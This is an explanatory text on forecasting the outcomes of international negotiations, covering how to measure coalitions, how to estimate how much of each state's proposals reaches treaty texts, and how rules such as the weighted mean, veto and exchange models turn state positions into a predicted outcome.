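The most direct evidence of coalitions is one state supporting or opposing another. *The institutionalization of a cleavage* (Castro and Kammerer, 2021) builds a dataset of these interactions between pairs of states, called dyads, from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reports on climate talks between 1995 and 2013. In November 1999, for example, the Bulletin reported an EU suggestion for getting all countries to limit their emissions, and China and India's reply that industrialised countries had the main responsibility. The coders recorded that China and India opposed the EU and agreed with each other.

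Four people coded 62,097 such events by hand. Their agreement on whether an event was cooperative or conflictual, corrected for chance, was between 0.90 and 0.98. That is much higher than coders usually achieve on stance, probably because these coders only had to judge who backed whom. Cooperative events outnumbered conflictual ones by about five to one, so a high count of cooperative events between two states means little by itself.

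The language-model dataset by Pang and colleagues extends this record to 2024. It covers 401 countries and blocs and 38 topics, and keeps the original passage beside each code so readers can check the coding. It contains 45,012 statements from 30 years, fewer than the human coders found in 19 years, so the two datasets probably count different things. Forecasters should compare them over the years they share before combining them.

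Speeches provide evidence even when states don't mention each other. A program can turn each country's speeches into a vector, a list of numbers, in which words that appear in similar contexts get similar values. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

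Vectors of (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a similarity of 6/10, or 0.6, and identical ones score 1. Pomeroy, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2018), in *Disunited Nations?*, point out that word counts also miss synonyms. If three states say "nuclear weapons are bad", "atom bombs are terrible" and "atom bombs are good", a word count rates the last two as most alike. Vectors help with synonyms, but they still mostly capture what a speech is about, and two governments can discuss the same subject and want opposite things.

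A joint submission is stronger evidence, because every government behind it has accepted a common text, though perhaps only as a compromise.

Votes are the easiest to compare. *Taxonomies of Networks* (2010) measures the tie between two countries as the share of General Assembly resolutions in a session on which both voted yes, both voted no or both abstained. Two countries that match on 85 of 100 resolutions have a tie of 0.85.

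### Dividing a network into communities

These ties form a network, and the next step is to divide it into groups with many ties inside them and few between them. A common score for a division is its modularity:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the tie between states $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the sum of state $i$'s ties, and $m$ is the sum of all ties in the network. The term $k_i k_j / 2m$ is the tie one would expect by chance between two states that are this active. The last factor, $\delta(c_i, c_j)$, is 1 if the two states are in the same group and 0 otherwise. For a division into groups, the formula simplifies to

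$$Q = \sum_{g}\left[\frac{L_g}{m} - \left(\frac{d_g}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

where $L_g$ is the sum of ties inside group $g$ and $d_g$ is the sum of its members' $k$ values.

Suppose states A, B and C all agree with one another, as do D, E and F, and C also agrees with D, for a total of seven ties. In the division {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, each group has three internal ties and a $d_g$ of 7, so $Q$ = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.36. Moving C to the other group lowers the score to 0.12, and putting all six states in one group gives 0. The program tries many divisions and keeps the one with the highest score.

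The method works badly when nearly everyone agrees, as often happens at the UN. Suppose there are two groups of three states, and states vote alike 90 percent of the time within a group and 80 percent of the time across groups. The true division then scores −0.07, which is lower than the score for putting all six states in one group, so the program would miss it. Pomeroy and colleagues avoid relying on modularity by finding close clusters in votes and in speeches separately, then searching for groups that are cohesive in both.

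### Ideal points from votes

The share of matching votes has another weakness. It rises when the Assembly passes many uncontroversial resolutions, even if no government has changed its mind. Ideal-point models try to separate a state's outlook from the agenda. In a simple version, the probability that state $i$ votes yes on resolution $v$ is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_v(\theta_i - \kappa_v)}}$$

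The state's ideal point is $\theta_i$, $\kappa_v$ is the point at which a state is equally likely to vote yes or no, and $\beta_v$ measures how sharply the resolution divides states. If $\beta_v$ is 2 and $\kappa_v$ is 0, a state at 0.5 has a 73 percent chance of voting yes and a state at −0.5 has a 27 percent chance. As with Wordfish, a program estimates all these numbers together from the record. The models researchers use for the UN also handle abstentions.

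An ideal point summarises a government's general outlook, so it can mislead on a specific dispute. Pomeroy and colleagues point to 1974, when Turkey invaded Cyprus and its fighter jets fought Greek ones. Based on that year's UN votes, the two countries had the most similar ideal points of any two NATO members. But the conflict was clear in their General Debate speeches, where each blamed the other for the crisis.

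### The split between states with and without obligations

The 1992 climate convention lists industrialised countries in its Annex I, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave binding emission targets to these countries but not to developing countries. Castro and Kammerer asked whether this legal division itself made states take sides, beyond differences in wealth, emissions or vulnerability.

The study used a relational event model, which treats the record as a sequence in which earlier events affect later ones. One part estimates whether a statement by one state about another will be cooperative or conflictual, and the other estimates how often the two will interact. Both parts use the states' characteristics and their history, such as whether the second state has supported the first before and whether they have shared allies or opponents.

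Two developing countries were more likely to cooperate than a developing country and an industrialised one. The model's coefficients imply that their odds of cooperating were about 12 times as high on emission cuts and 2.4 times as high on other topics. For two industrialised countries, the odds were 2.2 and 1.6 times as high. The probabilities differed less than the odds because most events were cooperative anyway. Castro and Kammerer estimate that cooperation was 7 to 27 percent more likely within a group, depending on the group and the topic.

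The effect did not grow over time, as it should have if states had bonded through years of meetings. Castro and Kammerer conclude that developing countries united mainly to protect their exemption from targets. Their earlier draft, *The politicization of the climate* (2017), describes an incident that fits this explanation. When Argentina proposed taking on a voluntary target in 1998, other developing countries fiercely opposed it because they feared pressure to do the same.

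Forecasters need to know why a coalition is united as much as whether it is, because a bloc that exists to defend a rule may loosen once states start negotiating a replacement. The 2015 Paris Agreement formally abolished the rigid division, but the study's data end in 2013, so they cannot show whether the blocs then weakened.

### Coalition membership and similarity of position

Speeches give a different picture of the same talks. Genovese, McAlexander and Urpelainen, in *Institutional Roots of International Alliances*, collected 959 speeches by 169 countries at the annual climate conferences from 2010 to 2016. They combined each country's speeches into one document and calculated the similarity of every pair among the countries that spoke regularly. They then estimated how much more alike two countries' speeches were if both belonged to a given coalition, after accounting for factors such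 as geography, income and UN voting:

| Coalition | Added similarity, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| AILAC (six Latin American countries) | 1.08 |
| BASIC (Brazil, South Africa, India, China) | 0.68 |
| Least Developed Countries | 0.39 |
| Like-Minded Developing Countries | 0.34 |
| OPEC | 0.02 |
| Alliance of Small Island States | −0.02 |

The first four results are statistically significant and the last two are not. Groups of countries with similar incomes generally spoke more alike than mixed groups. The island alliance includes both Singapore and Tuvalu, whose speeches were less alike than those of the average pair. Even the full model explained only about 8 percent of the variation in similarity. General outlook, measured by ideal points, helped little, since a gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a drop in similarity of only 0.04.

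Industrialised countries spoke more alike than developing ones, but Castro and Kammerer found that developing countries cooperated more. Both can be true because developing countries raise many different concerns in their prepared speeches but support each other when someone challenges their exemption. The record of who backed whom is therefore more useful than the similarity of speeches for predicting a dispute over obligations.

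Castro studied one coalition, the Like-Minded Developing Countries. She collected 222 submissions from 2013 to 2018, 70 from the coalition and 152 from individual members or smaller groups of them. She sorted their content into 30 topics using a topic model, a program that finds sets of words that tend to occur together. The coalition wrote a lot about finance and the principles of the convention but little about agriculture, gender or forests, which its members covered in their own submissions.

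This gap can come from disagreement or from a division of labour, and only reading the texts shows which. On forests, all 12 submissions came from individual members, who disagreed. Bolivia proposed a scheme that did not rely on markets, and Malaysia gave it only qualified support. On adaptation to climate change, Castro found that the coalition and its large members addressed the main item under negotiation, while smaller members described their own vulnerabilities and plans. Stronger members also wrote more papers of their own on average, although Castro had expected weaker members to write more because the coalition neglected them.

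### Tests on unseen data

Most of this research explains a record that the researchers already had in full, but a forecasting model needs to be tested on data it has not seen. *Contentions and Alliances in International Climate Negotiations* (Genovese, McAlexander and Urpelainen, 2019) reports two such tests. In the first, a program trained on the speeches from all but one climate conference identified which country had given each speech at the missing one. It was right 53 to 61 percent of the time, a high rate with 169 countries to choose from. The second test predicted whether two countries' speeches at the missing conference would be more alike than average. The similarity of their speeches at other conferences was a much better predictor than whether both countries were on the same side of the Annex I divide.

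These tests aren't quite forecasts, because the training data for an early conference included speeches from later ones. But the researchers also used earlier speeches to predict later ones in their later paper, and report that this worked well. A forecaster can therefore expect a government to sound much as it did last year. This stability also limits what the speeches can predict, because a measure that barely changes can't explain why one conference fails and another succeeds.

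In *Dynamic networks of negotiation for international climate change cooperation*, Almquist, Bagozzi and colleagues (2025) make this argument about formal blocs and look for ties that change from year to year. They linked two countries if either mentioned the other in its conference speech, using 1,513 speeches from 2010 to 2023. The best predictor of a link was again a link at the previous conference, which multiplied the odds by about 16. Membership in the Group of 77 and China had no clear effect.

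The study does not test whether the network predicts agreements, and its figures for 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement, are mixed. Only 0.37 percent of possible links existed, one of the lowest shares in the period. Yet clustering, the tendency of two countries linked to the same third country to be linked to each other, was the second highest. A forecaster would have had to choose which measure to rely on without knowing which one fit the outcome.

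Other studies test predictions of votes or wars. *Strategic Prediction with Latent Aggregative Games* (2019) modelled General Assembly votes from the text of resolutions and the influence of states on one another, and reports better predictions than a rival method for states new to the model. When Pomeroy and colleagues added their groups to a model of armed conflict, its average score on unseen data rose from 0.959 to 0.962, where 1 is perfect. Neither result is much evidence about whether states will agree on a treaty. *Achieving consensus in multilateral international negotiations* studies the Paris Agreement, using attendance at 295 climate meetings that preceded it, but it examines a single success after the fact. Without failed negotiations for comparison, a forecaster can't tell which patterns are signs of success.

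### Large blocs and small splits under consensus

Suppose 120 states want an outcome of 80 on an issue scale and would accept anything above 40, while one state will accept nothing above 30. Under a consensus rule, no text can pass, and the result would be the same if the bloc had 12 members instead of 120. Community detection would find the bloc easily, but the forecast depends on what the state outside it will accept.

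A coalition's size matters more when states can vote. The climate convention lets a three-fourths majority amend its annexes if consensus fails, so any coalition with more than a quarter of the votes can block a change. Developing countries had far more than that when Kazakhstan asked to join Annex I in 1999. Castro and Kammerer recount that industrialised countries welcomed the request, but several developing countries feared the precedent, and the amendment failed.

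A large bloc can still matter under consensus because it makes objecting easier for a reluctant state. A government that speaks for dozens of others can present its objection as a matter of principle, whereas it would take all the blame for a failure if it objected alone. Splits in a bloc are therefore useful to track, because they may make blocking politically harder even if no state changes its vote.

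Network methods can detect when a state changes coalitions. In the six-state example, suppose C stops agreeing with A and starts agreeing with E and F, as it already did with D. The modularity of the old division, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, falls from 0.36 to 0.12. Dividing the states into {A, B} and {C, D, E, F} now scores 0.18, so the program moves C into the group with D, E and F. Separate submissions on a disputed clause may reveal the shift earlier, if someone reads them to rule out that the states were just dividing the work.

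The value of a departure to a forecaster also depends on which country leaves. The Philippines quit the Like-Minded Developing Countries in December 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement, and took on the leadership of a group of vulnerable countries that wanted stronger climate action. Its exit showed that the coalition did not speak for all its members. But the Philippines had never been the main obstacle to a strong agreement. The oil exporters, which had more to lose from one, stayed in the coalition, so the exit revealed little about what they would accept. A concession from Saudi Arabia would have been far more informative. Argentina left in December 2015, too late to help forecast the Paris Agreement. Castro links both exits at least partly to changes in domestic politics, which a forecaster who reads only the negotiating record could easily miss.

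## How much of what states propose reaches the final text?

A coalition can stay united and still get little of what it asks for. To predict the content of an agreement from proposals, a forecaster has to know how often such proposals survive. The natural measure is the incorporation rate, the share of a state's proposals that appears in the adopted text:

$$R_i = \frac{\text{proposals by state } i \text{ that appear in the final text}}{\text{all proposals by state } i}$$

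The answer depends heavily on what counts as a proposal and what counts as reaching the final text. Most of the available figures measure how much of a new treaty repeats older ones, which is a related but different question.

### One clause, six rates

Suppose a chair's draft reads "States should report accidents." States A, B and C each propose "States shall report serious accidents within thirty days." State D, the most powerful of the four, likes the draft and proposes nothing. The states adopt "States should report serious accidents within thirty days."

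| What the analyst counts | Rate for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| The whole clause, word for word | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Ideas: a duty, a limit to serious accidents, a deadline | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| All words in the proposal | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Only the words that the draft lacked | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Words in shared runs of six or more | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Words in the final text that the proposal added | 4 of 8 (50%) |

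The last row uses the final text as the denominator instead of the proposal. This matters a lot for long treaties, because a state can get every word of a short amendment into a 200-page agreement and still account for almost none of the agreement's text.

None of the six rates counts D's success. D wanted to keep the word "should", and it survived, but D made no proposals, so its rate is zero divided by zero. The rates also give A, B and C equal credit, although perhaps only C's support made a difference. If A had also proposed a compensation fund and failed to get it, A's rate by proposal would be half of B's, even though the two had the same effect on the clause.

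### Matching words and counting edits

The simplest software looks for shared word sequences, as plagiarism checkers do. It marks every shared run of, say, six words and calculates how much of the text those runs cover. Long shared runs are good evidence of copying because they rarely occur by accident, but one changed word can break them. If the states in the example had agreed on sixty days, the longest shared run would have been four words, so the rate would have dropped from 75 percent to zero.

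Edit distance instead counts the changes that turn one text into another. The standard version, the Levenshtein distance, builds up the answer word by word:

$$E_{m,n} = \min\left(1 + E_{m-1,n},\quad 1 + E_{m,n-1},\quad r + E_{m-1,n-1}\right)$$

$E_{m,n}$ is the edit distance between the first $m$ words of the old text and the first $n$ words of the new one. The three options are deleting a word, adding a word, and moving on to the next pair, where $r$ is 0 if the two words are the same and 2 if one replaces the other. Changing "shall take steps" to "may take steps", as negotiators did in the cybercrime treaty, removed a legal duty but gives a distance of only 2, while reordering "human judgment and control" as "control and human judgment" gives a distance of 4.

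Drafters often move whole passages, and the Levenshtein distance counts this as deleting every word and typing it again. Hermansson and Cross (2016), in *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts*, designed an algorithm called DocuToads to avoid this. It works in three steps:

1. The program lays the two texts along the sides of a grid. A cell is 0 where the words differ. Where they match, the cell is one more than the cell diagonally above and to the left, so a run of matching words appears as 1, 2, 3 along a diagonal.
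2. It starts at the end of both texts and works back to the beginning, taking the cheapest step available. Keeping a word costs 0, replacing a word or moving a passage costs 1, adding or deleting a word costs 2, and any other jump costs 3. Moved passages have a minimum length of five words, so that common words such as "the" don't produce false moves.
3. It lists the steps it took, which gives a record of every word kept, added, deleted, replaced or moved. Researchers can sort this record by article and read each change in context.

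For the change in the cybercrime treaty, the grid looks like this:

| | shall | take | steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **may** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **take** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **steps** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

From the 2 in the corner, the program keeps "steps" and "take", reaches a row and a column of zeros, and records one replacement.

Hermansson and Cross tested DocuToads on 20 EU laws, using the Council's version, the Parliament's version and the final compromise for each. Its edit counts explained 84 percent of the variation in the number of amendments human coders found, compared with 73 percent for the Levenshtein distance. The gap came mostly from two laws in which drafters had moved long sections. For one of them, an education programme, the Levenshtein distance gave 1,768 edits between two versions and DocuToads gave 396. Where the program and the coders disagreed most, the coders had sometimes missed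 real changes. The program's main weakness is that it treats longer edits as more important, although many treaty disputes are about single words, such as a "not" or a new budget figure.

### Matching ideas and inferring authors

Comparing meanings should help identify proposals that states adopted in different words. Researchers can convert each proposal and each final clause into vectors and look for close pairs, or use a language model to judge whether the clause does what the state proposed. The vectors for "shall report" and "should report" can be nearly the same, so researchers have to check the legal verbs separately.

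*Main Act or Side Show?* (Alschner, Elsig and Wüthrich, 2022) describes one proposal whose idea spread without its wording and another whose wording spread without its intended meaning. In 1969 the World Bank's centre for settling investment disputes published model clauses for states to put in their treaties. The closest match in any later treaty was only 58 percent, yet 2,373 investment agreements refer disputes to the centre. In the 1970s developing countries promoted the phrase "appropriate compensation" so that governments could pay less than market value for property they expropriated. At least 73 treaties use the phrase, but it came to mean full market value. A verbatim count would wrongly score the first case as a failure and the second as a success.

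Authorship models try to estimate each state's share of a treaty even when no passage matches exactly. Lugg, Lund and colleagues (2019), in *Determining the Authorship of Preferential Trade Agreements*, assume that every word in a treaty comes from one signatory. That signatory picks a topic it likes to write about, and the topic supplies the word. The probability of word $w$ in treaty $d$ is then

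$$P(w \mid d) = \sum_a \psi_{d,a} \sum_t \theta_{a,t}\,\phi_{t,w}$$

where $\psi_{d,a}$ is state $a$'s share of the treaty, $\theta_{a,t}$ is how much that state favours topic $t$, and $\phi_{t,w}$ is how often the topic produces the word. Only the words and the signatories are known. The program assigns each word to a state and a topic at random, then reassigns the words one at a time to whatever fits the rest best, until the picture stops improving.

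The model estimates how much of a treaty each party wrote by comparing the frequencies of all words at once. With just one word, if "procurement" appears 4 times per thousand words in A's typical language, once in B's, and 3.1 times in their joint treaty, the best guess is that A wrote 70 percent of the treaty, since 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1.

Applied to 493 trade agreements, the model attributes 94 percent of the US–Colombia agreement to the United States. For NAFTA, the 1990s North American agreement, it attributes 41 percent to the United States, 37 percent to Mexico and 22 percent to Canada. States with larger economies than their partners generally had larger shares, while the size of a state's mission to the World Trade Organization, a proxy for negotiating skill, had no clear effect. The estimated economic effect is hard to believe, because it adds half a percentage point to a state's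 share for every $10 billion difference in economic size, so a $2 trillion gap would add 100 points. A more serious problem is that the model infers a state's preferences from the treaties it has signed, so a small state that has mostly accepted its partners' language may appear to prefer it.

### How much treaties copy from older treaties

The best-known result concerns the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among 12 Pacific Rim countries. *Who Wrote the TPP?* (Todd Allee and Andrew Lugg, 2016) compared its text with 74 earlier agreements that its members had signed. The ten closest were all US agreements, and the most controversial chapters drew heavily on US language. *Drafting Investment Law* (Chaisse, Elsig and colleagues, 2022) found that the investment chapter often matched earlier US agreements by 80 percent or more.

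The largest economy does not always write the treaty. Allee, Elsig and Lugg, in *Is the European Union trade deal with Canada new or recycled?*, found that most of the deal's text was new. The average earlier Canadian agreement supplied 15 percent of the text, compared with 5 percent for the average earlier EU agreement. For agreements from the previous five years, the gap narrowed to 23 percent against 18, but the Canadian agreements still supplied more, although the EU is by far the larger economy.

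Chaisse and colleagues studied the investment chapter of the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which 15 Asian and Pacific countries signed in 2020. China has the largest economy in the group, but its earlier trade agreements supplied an average of 9 percent of the chapter. Agreements negotiated jointly by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) supplied far more. China's average rises to about 27 percent when only the five investment treaties most like the chapter are counted, but those five include treaties that China reached with ASEAN or that Hong Kong signed.

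Kim (2015), in *The Language of Institutional Design*, compared more than 300 trade agreements with one another and found hardly any overlap. The studies used different methods:

| Study | Texts compared | What counts as a match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allee and colleagues | EU–Canada agreement with 49 earlier ones | Six identical words in a row | 7% on average, under 30% for any one |
| Chaisse and colleagues | RCEP investment chapter with 184 earlier treaties | Six identical words in a row | At most 42% from one treaty |
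| Alschner and colleagues | Investment treaties with institutions' model texts | Shared words in any order | 30% on average, under 40% in every year |
| Kim | Trade agreements with one another | Four identical words in a row | About 3% on average, median under 1% |

Kim's rule is the loosest of the three that require words in sequence, so it should have produced the most overlap. Two other choices probably reduced the overlap by more than the loose rule increased it. Most of Kim's pairs are treaties between unrelated countries, which had little reason to copy each other, whereas the other studies looked at the signatories' own earlier agreements. Kim also included the annexes, where states list products, reservations and exceptions that differ from deal to deal. An earlier study by Allee and Elsig, which used only the main documents, found a lot of copying, and Kim thinks the annexes may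 explain the difference.

The 30 percent for model texts is weak evidence that the models shaped the treaties, because any two bilateral investment treaties share 32 percent of their words on average simply by covering the same subjects. Tax treaties, by contrast, took about 70 percent of their text in a typical year from the model of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Alschner and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because one institution dominates tax, while several compete over investment.

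Averages over whole treaties also don't show differences between chapters. The EU–Canada agreement took 79 percent of its chapter on government procurement from the EU's agreement with Singapore. A non-governmental institute drafted a clause on investors' liability in 2006, and the clause appears word for word in a 2016 investment treaty between Morocco and Nigeria.

Overlap with an earlier treaty doesn't show which state wrote the language. Forty-two percent of the RCEP chapter came from the TPP's successor, which the remaining members signed after the United States withdrew. Chaisse and colleagues list that 42 percent under Japan, Australia and the individual ASEAN members, because all of them had signed the successor treaty. Much of the language was originally American, though the United States isn't in RCEP. Percentages from different treaties can't be added up, because several old treaties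 often contain the same sentence.

### From old treaties to actual proposals

All these figures measure reuse of earlier treaties. An earlier treaty is a reasonable guess at what a state wants, but it is a compromise with the other parties and leaves out any demands the state has made since. Measuring the true incorporation rate requires comparing the state's actual proposals with the final text.

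The closest example is an EU study, described by Hermansson and Cross, in which George Tsebelis and his co-authors tracked nearly 5,000 amendments to 231 pieces of legislation between 1988 and 1997 and recorded which ones the final laws adopted. They could do this because the EU publishes each institution's amendments. Few treaty talks do the same, but the September 2023 draft of the cybercrime treaty lists the states behind each amendment, so a researcher could check which ones reached the final text. Researchers could make looser comparisons using written submissions to the UN's Global Digital Compact or the November 2026 wording changes in the text on autonomous weapons.

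The measured share of a state's proposals that reach the final text depends on when the count starts. Iran's share for the last day of the cybercrime talks was zero, but that excludes anything it had won in earlier drafts.

### Who did well at Cancún?

Text matching doesn't help much when states disagree about an amount, such as how much rich countries should pay. Preference attainment, which is how close the outcome is to a state's initial position, works better for these disputes. *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations* (Weiler, 2012) measured it for the Cancún Agreements, the package produced at the December 2010 UN climate conference.

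The positions came from the same interviews that Bailer and Weiler used to check their codes. Delegates placed their countries on eight issues: emission targets for industrialised countries, targets and actions for developing ones, the role of markets, the financing of emission cuts and of adaptation, the allocation of money for each, and the rules for measuring, reporting and verifying what countries do. Weiler scored country $i$ on issue $j$ as

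$$s_{ij} = 100\left(1 - \frac{|p_{ij} - o_j|}{m_j}\right)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the country's position, $o_j$ is the outcome and $m_j$ is the largest possible distance from that outcome. If the outcome is 40 on a scale of 0 to 100, the largest distance is 60, and a country that wanted 70 scores 50.

A country may care about only one or two issues, so Weiler also calculated a total that takes salience into account:

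$$S_i = \sqrt{\sum_j w_{ij}\, s_{ij}^2}$$

Weiler set the weight $w_{ij}$ to the share of country $i$'s statements that dealt with issue $j$, using the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reports on 90 days of talks between 2007 and 2009. Because small delegations speak rarely, he based half of each weight on the statements of the country's main coalition. If a country scores 90 on one issue and 30 on another, its total is 78 when the first issue has 80 percent of the weight and 42 when the second does. The totals cover six issues because Weiler had no weights for the two allocation issues.

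In Weiler's study, New Zealand had the highest score at 95, China was in the middle with 49, and the United States was near the bottom with 15. After Weiler controlled for other factors, though, the largest economy could expect a score more than 30 points above the smallest. Vulnerability to climate change raised a country's score by up to 16 points, while a larger share of world emissions lowered it. Delegation size made no difference, much as trade missions made none in the study by Lugg and colleagues. Compromises and other soft tactics seemed to help on issues that a country talked about a lot, while threats and other hard tactics had no clear effect.

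Extreme positions reduced countries' success the most. Each extra point of distance from the average position lowered a country's success by between 0.6 and 1 point, and Weiler calls this probably his strongest finding. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because if the outcome lies near the average position, a country far from the average must also be far from the outcome, whatever its diplomats do.

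The low American score shows another problem, which is that a government can lose on the issue scale while giving up very little. The United States scored zero on both finance issues because it wanted voluntary and market-based contributions, while the agreements promised $100 billion a year. But industrialised countries made that promise jointly, and no single country owed a particular amount. Weiler expected the United States to pay only a small part.

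Weiler lists further reasons for caution. Cancún was an interim step, so a later treaty could reverse the ranking. He interviewed one delegate per country, some before the Copenhagen summit and some after it, and had to assume that positions had not changed in between. Countries can also get compensation outside the climate talks. Bolivia, one of the biggest losers there, had long wanted access to water and sanitation to be recognised as a human right, and the UN General Assembly recognised it.

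### Influence, luck and anticipation

New Zealand's 95 doesn't prove that New Zealand persuaded anyone. Influence is the difference a state makes, so measuring it requires the outcome that the others would have reached without that state, $o_{-i}$:

$$\text{influence}_i = |p_i - o_{-i}| - |p_i - o|$$

Suppose the outcome is 55. One state wanted 60 and came close to getting it, but had no influence because the others would have settled on 55 anyway. Another state wanted 100. It appears unsuccessful because it finished 45 points from its goal, but without it the outcome would have been 35, so it moved the result by 20 points. Researchers can't observe $o_{-i}$, the outcome without state $i$, so they have to estimate it from a model or from interviews with people who attended the negotiations.

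A country with moderate views on every issue will be close to the compromise on all of them, so it can score well without doing anything. Weiler argues that luck is unlikely to explain high scores across several issues, but this argument assumes that the issues are independent.

Anticipation is harder to detect than luck because a state with a credible threat to block may find its demands already in the text and have no reason to propose them, like D in the first example. Chairs write drafts they expect states to accept, as the chair of the cybercrime talks said she had done. China's small share of the RCEP chapter could have a similar explanation. Chaisse and colleagues call the result puzzling and leave open whether China failed to influence the chapter or was content with others' wording.

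Delegations also anticipate the outcome when they decide what to propose. A delegation that submits only what it expects to pass will have a high incorporation rate but may have changed very little, while one that deliberately asks for too much will have a low rate even if it gets everything it really wanted.

### Can past rates forecast a new text?

If 30 percent of a state's proposals have reached the final text in similar talks, a forecaster can start by giving each new proposal a 30 percent chance. If the rate holds, the expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent.

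Copying rates are more useful for predicting wording, provided that the parties have already written about the subject. A forecaster who expected the procurement chapter of the EU–Canada agreement to follow the EU–Singapore text would have been mostly right. But all of these studies started from a finished treaty and traced its sources. A forecaster has to choose the source in advance, and the EU–Canada agreement had 49 candidates. A fair test would fix a rule first, such as "the stronger party's latest agreement", and apply it to treaties still under negotiation. That rule would probably have worked well for the TPP. For the EU–Canada agreement, it would have picked the EU–Singapore text, which was the largest single source but supplied less than 30 percent of the wording. It would have done badly for RCEP, which contains little wording from China's trade agreements.

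Knowing that a country is powerful, is vulnerable or takes an extreme position also does little to predict how well it will do on a given clause. Weiler's models explained 56 percent of the variation in countries' overall scores but at most 16 percent of the variation on individual issues, where the typical error was over 30 points out of 100.

Information about the proposal itself probably helps a forecaster more than the proposer's record. Suppose a state able to block the text has objected to half of the proposals in the earlier example, and 5 percent of those survive, compared with 55 percent of the rest. The overall rate is still 30 percent, but a forecaster who uses the two rates can expect a Brier score of about 0.15 instead of 0.21.

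## How do models turn positions into a predicted outcome?

Once a forecaster has a position for every state, they need a rule to combine the positions into one predicted outcome. The simplest rules take a minute with a calculator, and the most elaborate simulate hundreds of separate negotiations. Different rules can produce very different forecasts from the same positions. In a large comparison using European Union decisions, the simple rules did about as well as the complicated ones.

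### Mean, median and veto

The weighted mean gives each position a weight equal to the state's influence, $c_i$, times its salience, $s_i$, which is how much the state cares about the issue:

$$\hat{o} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, s_i\, x_i}{\sum_i c_i\, s_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the state's position and $\hat{o}$ is the forecast. Suppose four states disagree about how strict a rule should be:

| State | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight | Weight × position |
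|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 0.9 | 36 | 3,600 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 0.6 | 36 | 2,880 |
| C | 20 | 90 | 0.5 | 45 | 900 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 207 | 7,380 |

The forecast is 7,380 / 207, or about 35.7. A plain average would be 50. The forecast is lower mostly because of D, which is the most influential state and one of the two that care most.

Influence is the hardest of these inputs to check. If D's influence were 50 instead of 100, the forecast would rise to 45.6, and experts can easily disagree by 50 points. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, reports a survey in which 18 practitioners rated the power of EU institutions from 0 to 100. Their ratings of the European Commission under one legislative procedure ranged from 10 to 100.

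Researchers call the weighted mean the compromise model, and it has a basis in bargaining theory. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of all parties' gains compared with having no deal. Suppose that failure would cost every state an amount $K$, and that an outcome $o$ costs each state the square of its distance from that state's position. With weights $w_i = c_i s_i$, the solution maximises

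$$\sum_i w_i \log\left(K - (x_i - o)^2\right)$$

When $K$ is much larger than the squared distances, this is almost the same as minimising $\sum_i w_i (x_i - o)^2$, and the weighted mean is the outcome that minimises that sum. The rule therefore suits negotiations in which every state would much prefer a poor deal to no deal.

Suppose the four states must decide unanimously and the status quo, meaning the outcome without an agreement, is 0. D already has what it wants, so it rejects any change, and the forecast is 0 instead of 35.7, regardless of the other three states' influence and salience.

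The veto model allows a range of outcomes if the most reluctant state, D, wants some change. A state that judges outcomes only by their distance from its position will accept anything closer than the status quo. If D's position were 10, it would accept any text up to 20, which is as far from 10 as the status quo at 0. The model doesn't predict which outcome in that range the states will agree on. In practice D's reservation point, the least favourable outcome it will accept, may be higher because it fears being blamed if the talks fail or wants something else from the other states.

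If a forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance that D will block, it is more useful to report a 60 percent chance of no change and a 40 percent chance of a text near 36 than to average the two forecasts. The average is about 14, which neither model predicts.

The median voter rule applies when a majority decides. If every voter prefers outcomes closer to its own position, the position with half the votes on either side can't lose to any alternative in a direct vote. In the example, half the total weight is 103.5. Adding up the weights from position 0 gives 90 after D and 135 after C, so the weighted median is C's position, 20. With one vote per state, there is no single median, and no majority can overturn an outcome between 20 and 80.

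Exaggeration affects the mean more than the median. If B asked for 100 instead of 80, the weighted mean would rise from 35.7 to 39.1, while the weighted median would stay at 20. The median is less useful when a treaty needs more than a simple majority. If three of the four states must agree, and A and B both want a strict rule, the outcome depends on what C will accept. With a status quo of 0, C would accept anything up to 40, so a rule that strict could pass despite D's objection.

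### The Exchange Model

All three rules treat each issue separately, but negotiators often concede on one issue to gain on another. The Exchange Model, which the sociologist Frans Stokman and colleagues developed, simulates these trades.

Suppose states E and F have equal influence and disagree about inspections and finance. E wants 100 on both issues and F wants 0 on both. E gives inspections a salience of 0.8 and finance 0.2, and F does the reverse. Without a trade, the weighted means are 80 on inspections and 20 on finance. If F gives way completely on inspections and E gives way completely on finance, the outcomes become 100 and 0. E gains 20 points on an issue with a salience of 0.8 and loses 20 on one with a salience of 0.2, a net gain of 16 − 4 = 12. F gains the same amount.

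In the full procedure described in *Predicting Paris* (Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2016), the program starts from the weighted mean on every issue. It then searches for pairs of states that could trade concessions because they are on opposite sides of the expected outcome on two issues and differ in which issue they care about more. Both partners must gain equally, so the state that would gain less from a complete swap concedes only part of the way. A trade goes ahead if neither partner has a better offer, and it is binding, so neither can later make a deal that harms the other.

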